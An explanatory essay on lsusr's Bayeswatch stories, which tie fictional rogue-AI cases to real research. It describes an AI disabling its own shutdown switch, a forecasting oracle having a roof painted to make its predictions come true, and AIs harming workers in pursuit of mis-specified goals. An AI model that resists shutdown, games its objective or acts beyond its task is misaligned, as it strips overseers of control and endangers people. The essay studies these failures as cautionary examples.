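# Bayeswatch: lsusr's stories about agents who hunt rogue AIs

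## The series, its setting and its characters

*Bayeswatch* is a series of fifteen very short science fiction stories that the pseudonymous writer lsusr posted on the internet forum LessWrong between May 2021 and April 2022. Its two main characters, Vi and Miriam, work for Bayeswatch, a world agency that tracks down and destroys dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The first few episodes resemble detective stories in which a machine has done something strange or horrible and the agents work out why. Later episodes are about the agency itself and whether it makes the world safer.

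LessWrong is a community blog about how to reason well. Its members were arguing about the dangers of AI long before most people had used any, and they also write a lot of fiction. According to LessWrong's *Fiction*, the forum's index of its stories, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to start the genre of rationalist fiction, in which characters solve their problems by thinking and the reader has a fair chance of finding the solution first. Sherlock Holmes stories fall short of this because Holmes explains the answer afterwards. Much of the other fiction on the site takes a rule of the world to an extreme conclusion.

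Some episodes of *Bayeswatch* let readers try to solve the mystery themselves. The third, "A Study in Scarlet", takes its title from the first Holmes novel. It gives its one important clue in the opening phone call and the agents' reasoning only at the end, so readers can stop and work on the problem. The later episodes give them less chance to do this. Scenes break off early and the agents refuse to confirm what they have done, so the reader has to guess at a good part of the action.

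lsusr had already posted a fair amount of fiction on the forum. *Luna Lovegood and the Chamber of Secrets*, a Harry Potter story, ran through at least eleven parts between 26 November and 27 December 2020. *Matryoshka Faraday Box* appeared on the same day as its first part, and *Hermione Granger and Newcomb's Paradox*, named after a well-known puzzle about rational choice, followed in December. The *Bayeswatch* stories are nearly all dialogue, in short flat sentences, with "said Vi" or "said Miriam" after almost every line and very little description. Other people can evidently recognise the manner, since lsusr later ran a $500 competition called "Write like lsusr". The idea for the series was not lsusr's alone: the credits at the end of the thirteenth episode thank Dov Random for helping to come up with it.

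### Publication and title

lsusr posted the first episode in May 2021, though some descriptions date the start of the series to 2020. The dates below follow the forum's index.

| Number | Title | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jewish Space Laser | 3 May 2021 |
| 2 | Puppy Muffins | 5 May 2021 |
| 3 | A Study in Scarlet | 7 May 2021 |
| 4 | Mousetrap | 19 May 2021 |
| 5 | Hivemind | 21 May 2021 |
| 6 | Mechwarrior | 7 June 2021 |
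| 7 | Wildfire | 8 September 2021 |
| 8 | Antimatter | 10 September 2021 |
| 9 | Zombies | 11 September 2021 |
| 10 | Spyware | 29 September 2021 |
| 11 | Parabellum | 9 October 2021 |
| 12 | The Singularity War | 10 October 2021 |
| 13 | Spaceship | 12 October 2021 |
| 9.5 | Rest & Relaxation | 4 April 2022 |
| 6.5 | Therapy | 4 April 2022 |

Six episodes came out within five weeks. After a three-month gap, the remaining seven followed between early September and mid-October. lsusr posted the two additions the following spring, seven minutes apart, and numbered them according to their place in the story. LessWrong estimates the reading time of each episode at one to four minutes, with a total of 37 minutes for the whole series.

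The name combines Bayes with *Baywatch*, the American television series about lifeguards on a California beach. Thomas Bayes was an eighteenth-century English clergyman whose theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and on LessWrong it is something like the model of good thinking. Yudkowsky, another writer there, had already used the name in five stories from 2008 and 2009 about a secret society, the beisutsukai. The word means "Bayes-user" in a sort of Japanese, according to *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, a page that collects the stories. The agents of Bayeswatch are less scholarly. "We do a lot of shooting first and asking questions never," Vi remarks in lsusr's *Bayeswatch 4*.

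The first episode's title plays on a joke that was then about three months old. JewThink's *Jewish Space Lasers* (2021) describes the wave of memes that followed the news that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, had blamed California wildfires on a secret Jewish space laser. In *Bayeswatch*, a giant space laser does exist, and requests to use it go to a man in Jerusalem.

### The premise

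The stories take place in a future where weak AI is cheap and ordinary businesses use it, including a muffin bakery and an obscure Chinese factory that makes barbells. AI also writes the software. When Miriam talks about the agency's early days, she has to explain to Vi that humans wrote the programs then, and that the programs had "more security holes than features". Strong AI is more expensive. A programmer at the barbell factory admits that the computer running the assembly line is barely a general intelligence, because the firm could never afford the computing power.

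Anyone who runs an AI must register it. Bayeswatch may destroy any machine that it judges to be unaligned, and it often destroys the building as well. National armies defer to the agency. In the second episode, a Chinese colonel with fifty soldiers and a tank waits to storm a factory until two Bayeswatch agents have flown in to assess the situation, and Miriam offers him the agency's written approval. In the third, she orders a strike from orbit by text message during brunch. Vi says in lsusr's *Bayeswatch 11* (2021) that the agency "suppresses AI through a monopoly of the use of force".

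Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want. An unaligned AI pursues something else. In these stories, a rogue AI is one that acts outside the task or the limits that people gave it. An unaligned machine with no power supply and no network connection may never do anything, so it need not be rogue. In lsusr's *Bayeswatch 9.5* (2022), a character says the agency's whole purpose is to prevent "unaligned AIs from going rogue", which allows for unaligned AIs that sit in storage.

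The agency's origins are somewhat unclear. In the seventh episode, Miriam dates its founding to "the 20s", and it already exists when it recruits her on Z-Day, the first time a strong AI went rogue. In *Bayeswatch* (2026), a retrospective written five years after the series, lsusr says the agency was founded after a biological disaster with mass casualties. Where the two accounts conflict, the episode seems the better guide to the story. Either way, Z-Day made governments take the agency seriously, and by the time Vi joins, it is so powerful that Miriam speaks of it as ruling the world.

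According to lsusr's retrospective, the series is built on the premise that solving the alignment problem requires the major governments to act together and suppress the most powerful AI systems. lsusr did not yet want such a policy in 2021, feeling that the singularity, the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow, was still too far off for the benefits of regulation to outweigh the drawbacks, and wanted to draw attention to those drawbacks. Miriam comes close to the author's position in the fourth episode, while she and Vi feed AI-made paintings into a bonfire. She lists the agency's expenses, dead agents and collateral damage, and then tells Vi that "the greatest casualty of regulation is novel machines".

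lsusr had a second aim, which explains why the early episodes differ so much from one another. In 2021 most discussion of alignment was theoretical and very general. lsusr went the other way and gave each kind of AI its own way of going wrong, on the view that different systems would need different solutions. Few of these machines resemble today's chatbots. GPT-3, an early large language model (a program trained on text to predict and produce more text), already existed, but ChatGPT was still more than a year away, and lsusr thought of language models as only one possible route to very powerful AI. They have no large part in the series until the ninth episode.

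### The characters

**Vi** is the recruit, quick and extremely able, and at first she mostly asks questions. She went into software because she saw the early internet as a libertarian utopia, and she now uses violence to stop other programmers from advancing the technology. When people ask why she stays, she says, "Someone has to save the world."

**Miriam**, Vi's partner, is the veteran. She smokes, wears heavy make-up that may cover scars, and answers awkward questions with "I can neither confirm nor deny", a phrase Vi later picks up.

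**Colonel Qiang** commands the Chinese soldiers around the barbell factory in the second episode. He would rather handle the matter alone but follows protocol. He returns late in the series.

**Eliza**, the agency's therapist, is an AI. She appears on a screen that fills half of the therapy room, can put agents on medical leave, and erases herself after each session. She shares her name with a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist.

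**Sherine Fakhrizadeh**, an AI researcher with a base at Natanz in Iran, is the agents' main human opponent. She says that Israel assassinated her grandfather for his work in physics and that Bayeswatch assassinated her father for his work in computer science. She sees the agency as a threat to everyone's freedom.

**Eitan** is a voice on the radio from Jerusalem. He can authorise the use of the space laser, and he owes Vi a favour.

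**Trinity** speaks for a collective on Hive Hill whose members have joined their brains into a hivemind. The collective admits only people with exceptional working memories and is rumoured to have been buying tanks.

### The machines and their vocabulary

lsusr almost never stops to explain a technical word. Vi and Miriam talk like colleagues, and several episodes turn on one term that a LessWrong reader of 2021 would have known already.

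AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle many kinds of task, whereas a chess program handles only one. The AGIs in *Bayeswatch* vary in intelligence, and some are less momentous than the term often suggests. The barbell factory, for example, has a licence for a "low-intelligence AGI", which Vi finds too dull to be worth the trip. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human. The stories have a few of these too, including one that forecasts the weather in Glasgow.

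That forecasting machine is meant to be an oracle, an AI that only answers questions or makes predictions and never acts. Oracles are attractive because they leave all the decisions to people. Bayeswatch enforces this strictly. Vi's rule is that any act of volition by an oracle, however small or harmless it looks, is a breach of containment punishable by immediate destruction.

A generative model learns from examples and then produces new things like them. An image generator trained on enough photographs of chairs, for instance, can draw a chair that nobody ever built. The barbell factory uses a generative model to design new products because manual labour is cheap there and good designers are expensive. The model has only its examples to go by, so if they contain something that the designers never thought to mention, it may reproduce it as part of the product.

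An em is an emulated mind, a person's mind run as software. The economist Robin Hanson popularized the word, using it for software that copies a person's brain in detail. lsusr uses it more loosely. An em in the ninth episode is "approximated from behavioral analysis", so its builders worked from the person's behaviour instead of their brain. lsusr has since explained that this came from a technique of the time for controlling a language model's behaviour, which was to give the model a personality based on a single person.

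Priors take a little arithmetic. A prior is what a reasoner or a learning system assumes before it sees the evidence at hand, and the word comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

LessWrong's *Bayes Theorem* uses A for the claim and B for the evidence. P(A) is the prior probability of the claim, and P(A|B) is its posterior probability, after seeing the evidence. P(B|A) is how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true.

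Suppose an inspector believes that one factory AI in a hundred has gone rogue, and her alarm goes off for 90% of rogue machines and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 machines, she would expect 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so if the alarm goes off, the chance that the machine is rogue is 90 in 585, or about 15%. A more suspicious colleague who started from one in ten would expect 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, and would put the chance at 67%. Only the colleague is likely to send for the bomb, although both applied Bayes' theorem to the same alarm.

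A learning machine has priors as well, whether or not anybody chose them. Its design makes some patterns easy for it to find and others hard, before it has seen any data. Miriam complains that the builders of the early machines never made these assumptions explicit, and took "the implicit priors of whatever architecture got results quickly". She also tells Vi that "good priors are dangerous". A machine whose starting assumptions fit the world ought to make fewer mistakes, but it also needs very little evidence to work out how things are and how to change them. If it is unaligned, people have less time to notice.

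## How the machines go wrong in the first four episodes

lsusr told a reader of the first episode that the plots come from real failures of machine learning, moved into a futuristic setting. The structure comes from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, a collection of stories about robots whose odd behaviour turns out to have a logical cause, with a pair of detectives added.

### The spaceship designer

Vi's first mission is a routine inspection of Goldberg Aerospace, an Israeli company whose AGI designs spaceships. The engineers enter a mission's parameters and component prices, and the AI returns a schematic. Eitan, the chief engineer, later owes Vi a favour, presumably from this visit.

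Eitan has a plausible argument that the AI is safe. His team wrote it in a functional style, where each part of the program computes an output from its inputs and changes nothing else. He reasons that such a program has no concept of time, and therefore no concept of causation, so it cannot be an agent. "It's just a calculator," he tells the inspectors. The AI has no network connection and sits in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. A separate computer runs the factory.

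All of this limits what the AI can do to the world directly, but its designs still reach the outside world. The only failures so far have come from people misreading the designs, so the engineers connect the AI's output straight to the factory, and nobody looks closely at the third ship before its launch.

The mistake that matters is in the scoring. The engineers penalise designs for environmental damage, using a standard measure made for the Earth's atmosphere. Since pollution means little in outer space, their code switches the penalty off once the ship reaches escape velocity. But escape velocity is a speed, and a ship can reach it while still close to home. At a distance r from the centre of the Earth, it is

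v = √(2GM/r)

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass. That comes to about 11.2 kilometres per second at ground level and 10.9 at an altitude of 300 kilometres. A fast ship just above the atmosphere therefore counts as being in outer space, and from then on any damage it does to the Earth costs the design nothing.

The AI has designed a ship propelled by the shock waves of atomic bombs. Vi realises this as she watches the rocket tilt east, and shouts "Project Orion". Orion was a real proposal, and Centauri Dreams' *Solar Sails for Space Weather* describes the physicist Freeman Dyson working on it at General Atomic in 1958, with atomic devices exploding behind huge pusher plates. In the story, explosions so near the Earth would wreck satellites and electronics across the Middle East, and Israel's neighbours might well take them for an attack. One reader wondered whether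 Vi had spotted the pusher plate or had just belatedly realised how bad the objective was. The reader also asked why anyone would ever turn off the protection of the Earth partway through a mission.

The technicians then try to shut the ship down but can't. Miriam explains that the AI has no concept of human beings, so it treated the shutdown switch as a fault that makes a spaceship stop working, and fixed it. Eitan's team has to use a giant laser, built to push a solar sail towards Neptune, against its own rocket.

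AI researchers call the first failure specification gaming, in which a system does well on the goal as written but badly on the goal as intended. The missing switch shows that a machine can defeat a shutdown without wanting to survive, or wanting anything at all. Eitan may even be right that his AI is not an agent. It is hard to call the AI rogue in the series' own sense of the word, because it did its task within the limits the engineers wrote down.

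### Puppies, muffins and hands

The second episode has two cases, and Miriam tells the older one as a hint. When she was young, she inspected a muffin factory that followed every regulation and even complied with Asimov's Three Laws, the first of which forbids robots from injuring humans. The owners wanted cute muffins, so they trained the AI on a Reddit page of cute pictures. The AI began buying puppies. Its engineers found this charming and thought they might have solved the alignment problem.

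The engineers had also told the AI to make blueberry muffins. In a photograph, a puppy's head, with its dark eyes and nose, looks a lot like a blueberry muffin, and Miriam leaves Vi to infer what the AI did. Asimov's law didn't protect the puppies because they aren't human. The engineers were optimistic when the AI bought puppies, but the purchase was almost no evidence that it understood cuteness, since an AI that mistook puppies for ingredients might buy them too.

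The main case is the barbell factory, where the workers have died and a police team has gone in and not come out. Paul, a programmer who survived, says nobody smelled anything before people started dying and that the fire doors had locked. He barricaded himself in his office and breathed air from the window. Vi works out that the AI released argon, an odourless gas that displaces the oxygen in a room, and that the computer that ran the robots also controlled the fire-suppression system.

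That explains how the workers died. As for why, Paul guesses that the machine was jealous. Miriam ignores this, asks why a factory with such cheap labour needed an AI, and flinches when he mentions the generative model. Her top priority had been to recover the hard drives, in case the incident was part of a wider threat, but now she tells the colonel that she doesn't need them.

The staff had trained the model on pictures of people lifting weights, marking the region of each picture that counted as the barbell. Because lifters grip the bar, the marked region easily includes their hands. The model learned that hands are part of a barbell, so the factory took hands from people. The soldiers bring out bodies without hands, a few without half their forearms, and one without its neck and shoulders, where a lifter rests the bar for a squat.

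A reader recognised the example and posted a picture from the research behind it. lsusr, who had looked for the same picture while writing the story but couldn't find it, thanked the reader. It was almost certainly one of the dumbbell images from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog. The researchers took a neural network trained to recognise objects, started from random noise, and changed the image step by step towards whatever the network classed as a dumbbell. They also kept neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in real photographs. The dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

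Those images are old now, but the underlying fault, which researchers call a spurious correlation, persists. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2025), Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues asked an image generator for a butterfly in a beehive and often got a butterfly on a flower. Ducks nearly always came with water. These generators start from noise and settle a picture's layout in the first few steps, after which they can't revise it. A request for a howling wolf at midday produces a night sky and a moon almost at once, and the word "midday" has little effect later. Huberman and colleagues got better pictures by starting with a stand-in, such as a dog, and changing the request to a wolf once the daylight was in place.

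Models that answer questions about pictures have similar trouble. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such correlations, including one that leads a model to mistake someone walking with ski poles for someone skiing. All 15 models they tested did worse than random guessing on the original images, partly because the researchers started from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had already got wrong. New images made for the test are better evidence, and the best model got 51% of those right, against 82% on ordinary questions. The models generally did better with things that look alike, such as puppies and muffins, than with things that often appear together, such as hands and barbells.

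A model can also make associations that nobody thought to look for. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the pictures that a model ranks highest for a query with the whole collection it chose from. Searching a set of faces for "good", one model returned a disproportionate number of smiling ones. The barbell factory had the same problem, because nobody there had thought to mention hands.

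A picture of a dumbbell with an arm on it is harmless, but the factory's AI was dangerous because it could also lock doors, release gas and operate robots. Paul says they gave it some manufacturing work because having a body helps an AI design products that suit people.

### The scarlet roof

In the third episode, Miriam hears by phone that someone has painted the roof of the Glasgow Weather Prediction Center scarlet. She rings the building, pretends to be its management, says she has hired contractors to paint the roof, and asks the secretary to check their work. The paint is still wet. Miriam sends a text, and a little over an hour later a missile from orbit drops a bomb whose electromagnetic pulse destroys every computer in the building. Miriam doesn't ask Vi what she would have done until after the strike.

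Vi reasons as follows:

1. The roof is flat and the building is the tallest around, so nobody on the ground can see the paint. Only something in the air or in orbit can.
2. Painting it costs resources and does nothing useful. This goes beyond human stupidity, so a malfunctioning AI is responsible.
3. The AI in question is presumably the one in the building, a superintelligence that forecasts the weather.
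4. That AI is supposed to be an oracle. Having a roof painted is an act of volition, so under the agency's rule the machine must go.
5. Its motive was to make its predictions match reality by changing reality.

Researchers have studied the last step. Three months before the episode, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warned about oracles built to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. An oracle with enough freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose a phrasing that becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the example of an AI that forecasts share prices. People trade on its forecasts, so the forecasts help set the prices.

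Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works through the case of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 10%, that comes true, and if it announces 90%, so does that. Write B for her success, A for everything known beforehand and p for the announced probability. An answer is self-consistent if

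P(B | A, answer = p) = p

and here more than one value of p passes the test. The oracle has to pick one, and the choice changes the founder's life for reasons that her question never supplied. Heitzig worries that a capable system could bend the choice towards outcomes it happens to favour, such as a world that is easier to predict.

A scored forecaster might favour one because it can lower the average penalty. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If the true chance of rain is q, a forecaster that honestly reports q has an average penalty of q(1 − q). When the chance of rain is 50%, that is 0.25. If the machine can push the chance up to 95%, the average penalty falls to 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and the forecast is still honest.

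Researchers have proposed ways to remove an oracle's incentive to influence the world through its answers. A counterfactual oracle sometimes has its answer erased before anyone reads it, and it always predicts what would happen if nobody read it. Heitzig objects that when the user does read the answer, the prediction describes the wrong world. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule that leaves it no choice. Neither design would have protected the Glasgow roof, because the oracle in that story apparently hired a painter rather than relying on its answers to influence the world.

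Miriam objects that one roof won't control the weather. Vi replies that weather is subject to the butterfly effect, in which tiny causes grow into large ones, and that the AI does not yet understand the difference between reality and its simulations. To choose the one small change that brings rain next month, a machine would need almost perfect knowledge of the atmosphere today. It has that knowledge only inside a simulation, so a machine that confused its simulation with reality might well think painting one roof was enough.

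Some readers weren't persuaded. One pointed out that a machine exploiting chaos would have no reason to limit itself to its own neighbourhood, let alone its own roof. The same reader suggested more ordinary explanations, such as that scarlet may have been the cheapest rust-resistant paint or may help pilots see the building above low fog. Another asked whether an AI handled the building's maintenance and whether any other roof in the city had turned red. Miriam never looks into any of this. She confirms by phone that the roof is red, but she claims to have ordered the work herself, so the secretary has no reason to mention anyone else who might have.

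The first of these readers did not say that the strike was wrong, only that it depends on priors and on how bad each outcome would be. The following numbers are invented. Say that the odds of a breach at the centre were 1:1,000 before the phone call, and that a scarlet roof is 50 times as likely if there has been a breach as if there hasn't. That factor of 50 is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds by it:

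posterior odds = 1/1,000 × 50 = 1/20

Odds of 1:20 are a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. So the machine is probably innocent.

Now let C be the cost of a strike, L the loss from a missed breach, and p the probability of a breach. Assume that a strike is sure to prevent the loss. Doing nothing costs pL on average, while a strike costs C whether or not the machine is guilty, so the strike pays when

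p > C/L

If a missed breach would be a thousand times as bad as a strike, the threshold for firing is 0.1%. The chance of a breach is 5%, far above that, so Miriam should fire, although in 20 cases out of 21 she will destroy a machine that is working properly. If a missed breach would be only ten times as bad, the threshold is 10% and she should investigate instead.

The readers' objections lower the likelihood ratio. Cheap paint and foggy airspace make a red roof more likely without a breach, and the point about chaos makes it less likely with one. Suppose that together they bring the ratio down from 50 to 5. The probability drops to about 0.5%, which still justifies a strike at the first threshold. The prior alone, 1 in 1,001, is only just below that threshold of 1 in 1,000. An agency that believes in losses of that size will bomb a building over almost any oddity, so better detective work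 would rarely change its decision.

Other people and machines could learn to exploit that. One reader suggested that the culprit was a finance AI that wanted to corner the market in weather-related bets and had the roof painted so that Bayeswatch would remove one of its competitors' sources of information. In that case, the strike helps the rogue machine, which is somewhere else, instead of stopping it.

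### The garden and the mine

The machine in the fourth episode carried out its task and shut itself down before Bayeswatch saw it. Miriam describes the case while she and Vi burn paintings. It was one of her first missions, to a compound in the mountains of California. An engineer who had been an early employee of a moderately successful startup had built what she calls an error-entropy minimizer, and she still does not know what it was for. The agents found a few deactivated robots, a rack of servers overwritten with random data, and the body of the engineer, who had died of natural causes as far as Miriam could tell.

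They also found a garden, like a Zen garden grown out of 3D-printed crystals, with plants that had outgrown the pattern they were once part of. Vi, looking at a bad phone photo, calls it the most beautiful thing she has ever seen. It reminds her of an index card that a physics student she once dated was allowed to take into an exam, with equations packed so tightly that they were almost encrypted. She concludes that the machine finished its job and then rearranged its surroundings to suit its own sense of beauty. But nobody knows what the job was, so the garden may have been what the engineer wanted.

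Miriam attributes the result to "good priors and resource constraints". Good priors are accurate starting assumptions, and they can reduce the time people have to notice a problem. Suppose two machines are trying to learn how a lock works, and each test doubles the odds of the true explanation. The first machine starts with odds of 1:1,023 on the truth and needs ten tests to pass even odds. The second starts with 1:3 and needs only two. Anyone watching the second machine has eight fewer chances to see signs of trouble, and its better starting assumptions don't make it care about those people.

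The resource constraints may have saved everybody. The machine in the compound had only a courtyard, some robots and whatever an engineer of moderate means could buy. Miriam says that with priors that good, they were lucky it didn't turn the universe into paperclips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything, people included, to make more. Vi wonders whether people could make such art on purpose, but sees that a simulation, though a safer place to try, can't impose real shortages.

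The agents had come in over the wall, but they left by the front door, and opening it set off a Claymore, an anti-personnel mine. Miriam's mentor took most of the blast. When Vi asks why the AI wanted to kill them, Miriam answers, "It didn't care about us." The machine had set the mine to protect the garden during construction and didn't bother to disarm it when the garden was finished.

A machine will disarm the mine if the expected harm to people, multiplied by the weight it gives to human welfare, is greater than the trouble of disarming it. A malicious machine gives human welfare a negative weight and might lay a second mine, while an indifferent machine gives it zero weight and leaves the first one armed even if disarming it would take a single command. Miriam's mentor would have lived if the machine had cared about people even slightly, or if the agents had gone back over the wall.

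## The agency's methods and the war that ends the series

By the time Vi joins, Bayeswatch is unlikely to send agents over the wall of that compound. In the early days AIs were rare and nobody knew what they could do, so seeing one was worth the risk to agents. Now AIs are cheap. "Personnel are expensive. AIs are replaceable," Miriam tells Vi, and the agency destroys suspect machines first and seldom investigates them afterwards.

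In the same conversation, she calls "novel machines" regulation's greatest casualty. If somebody built the garden's maker now, she says, the agency would decommission it before it could start on the garden. The policy also harms the agency's own work, because when agents bomb a machine without examining it, nobody finds out how it failed, and the next engineers can repeat the mistake.

Vi also learned in training never to "go full cyber" against an AI. At least a tenth of every assault force must be human, because a capable AI may hack the robots. Miriam compares sending a drone after a misaligned AI to sending a set of lockpicks to check whether a magician has escaped from his cell. The usual force is nine-tenths robots, which keeps most people out of danger and still includes some soldiers the AI can't reprogram. The rule also allows an all-human force, and at the barbell factory the Chinese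 army sends in only people and leaves its battle droids outside. Vi thinks this is a precaution against hacking, but Miriam says the army is "just minimizing loss of capital".

The agency keeps secrets even from its own staff. Some of its security clearances are so secret that they have no names, and its therapy room hangs from wires in a vacuum so that no sound gets out. This secrecy may stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it also leaves very few people able to object to what the agency does.

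### The hivemind and the clones

Bayeswatch doesn't appear in the fifth episode. Nineteen-year-old Trinity Rees wants to join a collective of five people who have linked their brains. A notary checks her DNA, records her consent, and makes sure she understands the procedure, which she explains better than he does. Under the agreement, she will give up five-sixths of her personality, and each of the others will give up a sixth of theirs to make room for hers, so all six brains end up with the same mixture.

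But the collective has altered the connection so that data flows only into her head. Nobody examines the machine, though the notary examines the person thoroughly. The collective overwrites her and takes her body, and the clamp on her jaw keeps her from screaming. lsusr told a reader that the contract was written on the assumption that the exchange would be equal, because the technology once allowed nothing else, and that the law had failed to keep up.

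The rule about human soldiers applies in the sixth episode. An AI at a cloning facility in the Congolese forest has gone rogue and become, in effect, a hostile state. By the time Bayeswatch noticed, the problem was too big for it to handle alone, and negotiating with governments took more time. Vi, who took what was supposed to be an internship before college, drops from a plane in an armoured suit with four battle droids. When she points out that she knows nothing about combat, her commander, Gizenga, replies that the droids know how to fight and that her job is to "maintain alignment".

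In practice she answers the system's prompts. Children with AK-47s come over a hill, appearing on her infrared display as red shapes barely over four feet tall. The system warns her that engaging will cause deaths and asks whether to go ahead. She whispers yes. Flamethrowers and machine guns end the fight in ten seconds, before the children can fire a shot. A second wave is five minutes away, and she approves that engagement in advance.

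Having a person approve each attack protects against a droid that has changed sides. It does much less to protect against a bad order. Vi sees only heat on a screen and has already heard that nothing biological may leave the area, so her commanders have left her very little to decide by the time the prompt appears. She may have been right to fire. She later asks the agency's therapist, Eliza, whether she should have let the clones break quarantine or shoot her.

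Eliza first raises the mission in episode 6.5. She whispers the name of Bangui, the city the cloners served, and says that Vi is too young to cope with the psychological weapon they used, presumably the children. Vi will neither confirm nor deny that she has ever been there. She says that if the agency wants to treat her for trauma, it should tell her in writing where she got it. Eliza then reveals that Miriam has recommended Vi for promotion and that only the psychiatric approval is missing, and adds, "Congratulations, Agent." The conversation may have been a test of discretion, but either way the agency promotes Vi for refusing to discuss what she has been through.

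### Z-Day and the forest fire

In the seventh episode, 99% of the world's internet-connected devices broadcast the same anonymous message. It declares Bayeswatch disbanded and gives its staff an hour before the automated weapons of the United States, China and Russia begin destroying its buildings. World leaders must go to the United Nations in New York for instructions, and anyone who resists will die.

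Miriam leads Vi down through the headquarters to a vault that could survive a nuclear bunker buster. The lock pricks her hand. Vi wonders what use a blood test is without a guard to check whose blood it is, and Miriam explains that the lock tests for Z-Day antibodies, not identity. A briefcase is frozen to the floor inside the vault. They chip it free, shoot their way out through the hangar door in a stealth aircraft, and spend the night in a poisoned wasteland.

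There Miriam describes Z-Day. She was a volunteer with a group of rationalists who prepared for disasters, including artificial pandemics, and she had joined mostly for the camping and the company. When zombie outbreaks began simultaneously in cities from London to Shanghai, she assumed that an augmented reality game had got out of hand. All of these cities had major stock exchanges, but people noticed that only much later. The American government thought terrorists had engineered the plague, because many officials doubted that anyone could build a strong AI. Bayeswatch understood the threat, located the source, and sent Miriam's group into New York with the coordinates. When Vi assumes they went to destroy the AI, Miriam shakes her head and pats the briefcase.

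Earlier, Vi had noticed that Miriam didn't seem surprised by the broadcast. Miriam answered that Bayeswatch's existence makes a catastrophe more likely. She compared the world to a forest where putting out the little fires lets dead wood build up "until every spark causes a conflagration".

Her claim is easiest to test with some symbols. Let N be the average yearly loss from the small disasters that the agency prevents, L the loss from a large one, and d the amount by which suppression raises the yearly chance of a large one. The agency does more harm than good if

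d × L > N

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the small disasters would kill 1,000 people a year and a large one would kill 100 million. Then Miriam is right if suppressing the small ones raises the yearly chance of a large one by more than 1 in 100,000. If suppression instead lowers that chance by 1 in 100,000, the agency saves an average of 2,000 lives a year, twice as many as it saves by preventing the small disasters alone. Nobody in the story could measure so small a difference, so the argument depends on whether anything in the world of AI builds up like dead wood.

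A small forest fire burns fuel that a later fire would have used, but a small AI disaster leaves the world's computers in place. It makes the next disaster less likely only if people learn from it or become more careful. The agency's habit of destroying machines unexamined does the most damage here, because it stops the disaster but also keeps people from learning from it. Other dangers build up too. Governments have handed their weapons to automated systems, which the sender of the broadcast could turn against Bayeswatch, and the agency's killings have made it enemies.

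The cloning facility is evidence against letting small fires burn. It began as a small failure that nobody stopped, and within weeks it had an army. A forester can sensibly let small fires burn if he can tell which ones will stay small, but Bayeswatch can't tell which AI failures will, and Z-Day gave it good reason to fear being wrong. Miriam's comparison is a decent argument for studying small failures closely, but a much weaker one for leaving them alone.

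### Juba and Natanz

The briefcase holds vaccine, syringes, and the captured Z-Day AI, a tangle of circuits around a slab of computing material. In the eighth episode the agents don't know who their enemy is. They reason that it must be somewhere with advanced industry and without a police state that Bayeswatch supports, but that still leaves Taiwan, Singapore, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. So they set a trap:

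1. Vi vaccinates herself, and Miriam takes out the aircraft's rescue beacon, which gives off antineutrinos when someone activates it remotely.
2. They travel to Juba, the capital of South Sudan, and Miriam sells the AI to a pawnbroker with the beacon hidden inside. He plugs it into his laptop and can't take his eyes off the screen.
3. Miriam accepts the few thousand credits in his till and pays a driver half of it to get them out of the city at once.
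4. Soldiers of a "New World Government" march through the burning city, wrap the whole shop in foil that blocks radio signals, and fly it to their base.
5. The foil doesn't stop antineutrinos, which pass through almost anything. Only Bayeswatch can afford a detector good enough to trace them, and it places the base in the mountains near Natanz, in Iran.

In the ninth episode, Vi enters the base by walking past a guard and lying down in the dirt. The soldiers search her for explosives, handcuff her, and take her inside for questioning while she counts the seconds. Then the three men in the room collapse at the same time, almost certainly because she has brought in the Z-Day virus. She frees herself, shoots them in the head, and moves through the building.

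Miriam, meanwhile, radios for permission to land. She says that a rogue AI has taken over the base and released the virus, and that she has the cure. She advises the air traffic controllers to barricade their tower and turn off their internal radios because this is an "AI Box scenario", in which people must limit contact with an AI that might talk its way out of confinement. This is standard safety advice, but here it stops the controllers from finding out what is really happening.

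A voice on the intercom introduces itself as Sherine Fakhrizadeh and offers to negotiate. Sherine left days ago, and the agents are talking to her em, which has been running the base. It calls Bayeswatch "a textbook case of regulatory capture" and a threat to all freedom on Earth. Vi replies that AI threatens all life. She calls Sherine a mad supervillain and Sherine calls her a fascist thug. The negotiation goes no further.

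Regulatory capture usually means that an agency serves the industry it regulates, and the series never shows a company benefiting from Bayeswatch in this way. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger. The em points out that Miriam released a rogue AI in Juba that same week, and Miriam replies only that she can neither confirm nor deny it. But if Sherine's side sent the broadcast, as seems likely, it has threatened to kill everyone who resists, which is hard to reconcile with defending freedom. The em's last words are a recitation in praise of righteous government, before Vi's electromagnetic bomb destroys it.

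In lsusr's *Bayeswatch 9.5*, Eliza tells Vi that she is "racking up quite the body count". Vi defends the killings at Natanz and at the cloning facility, but Eliza says she isn't referring to either. Vi had left Juba out of her report, but the agency's analysts worked out that she or Miriam had released the AI on the city's civilians to provoke the enemy. Vi argues that Bayeswatch would otherwise no longer exist, and asks why an unaligned AI was in the basement if nobody intended to use it. Eliza says Vi's security clearance is too low for her to be told.

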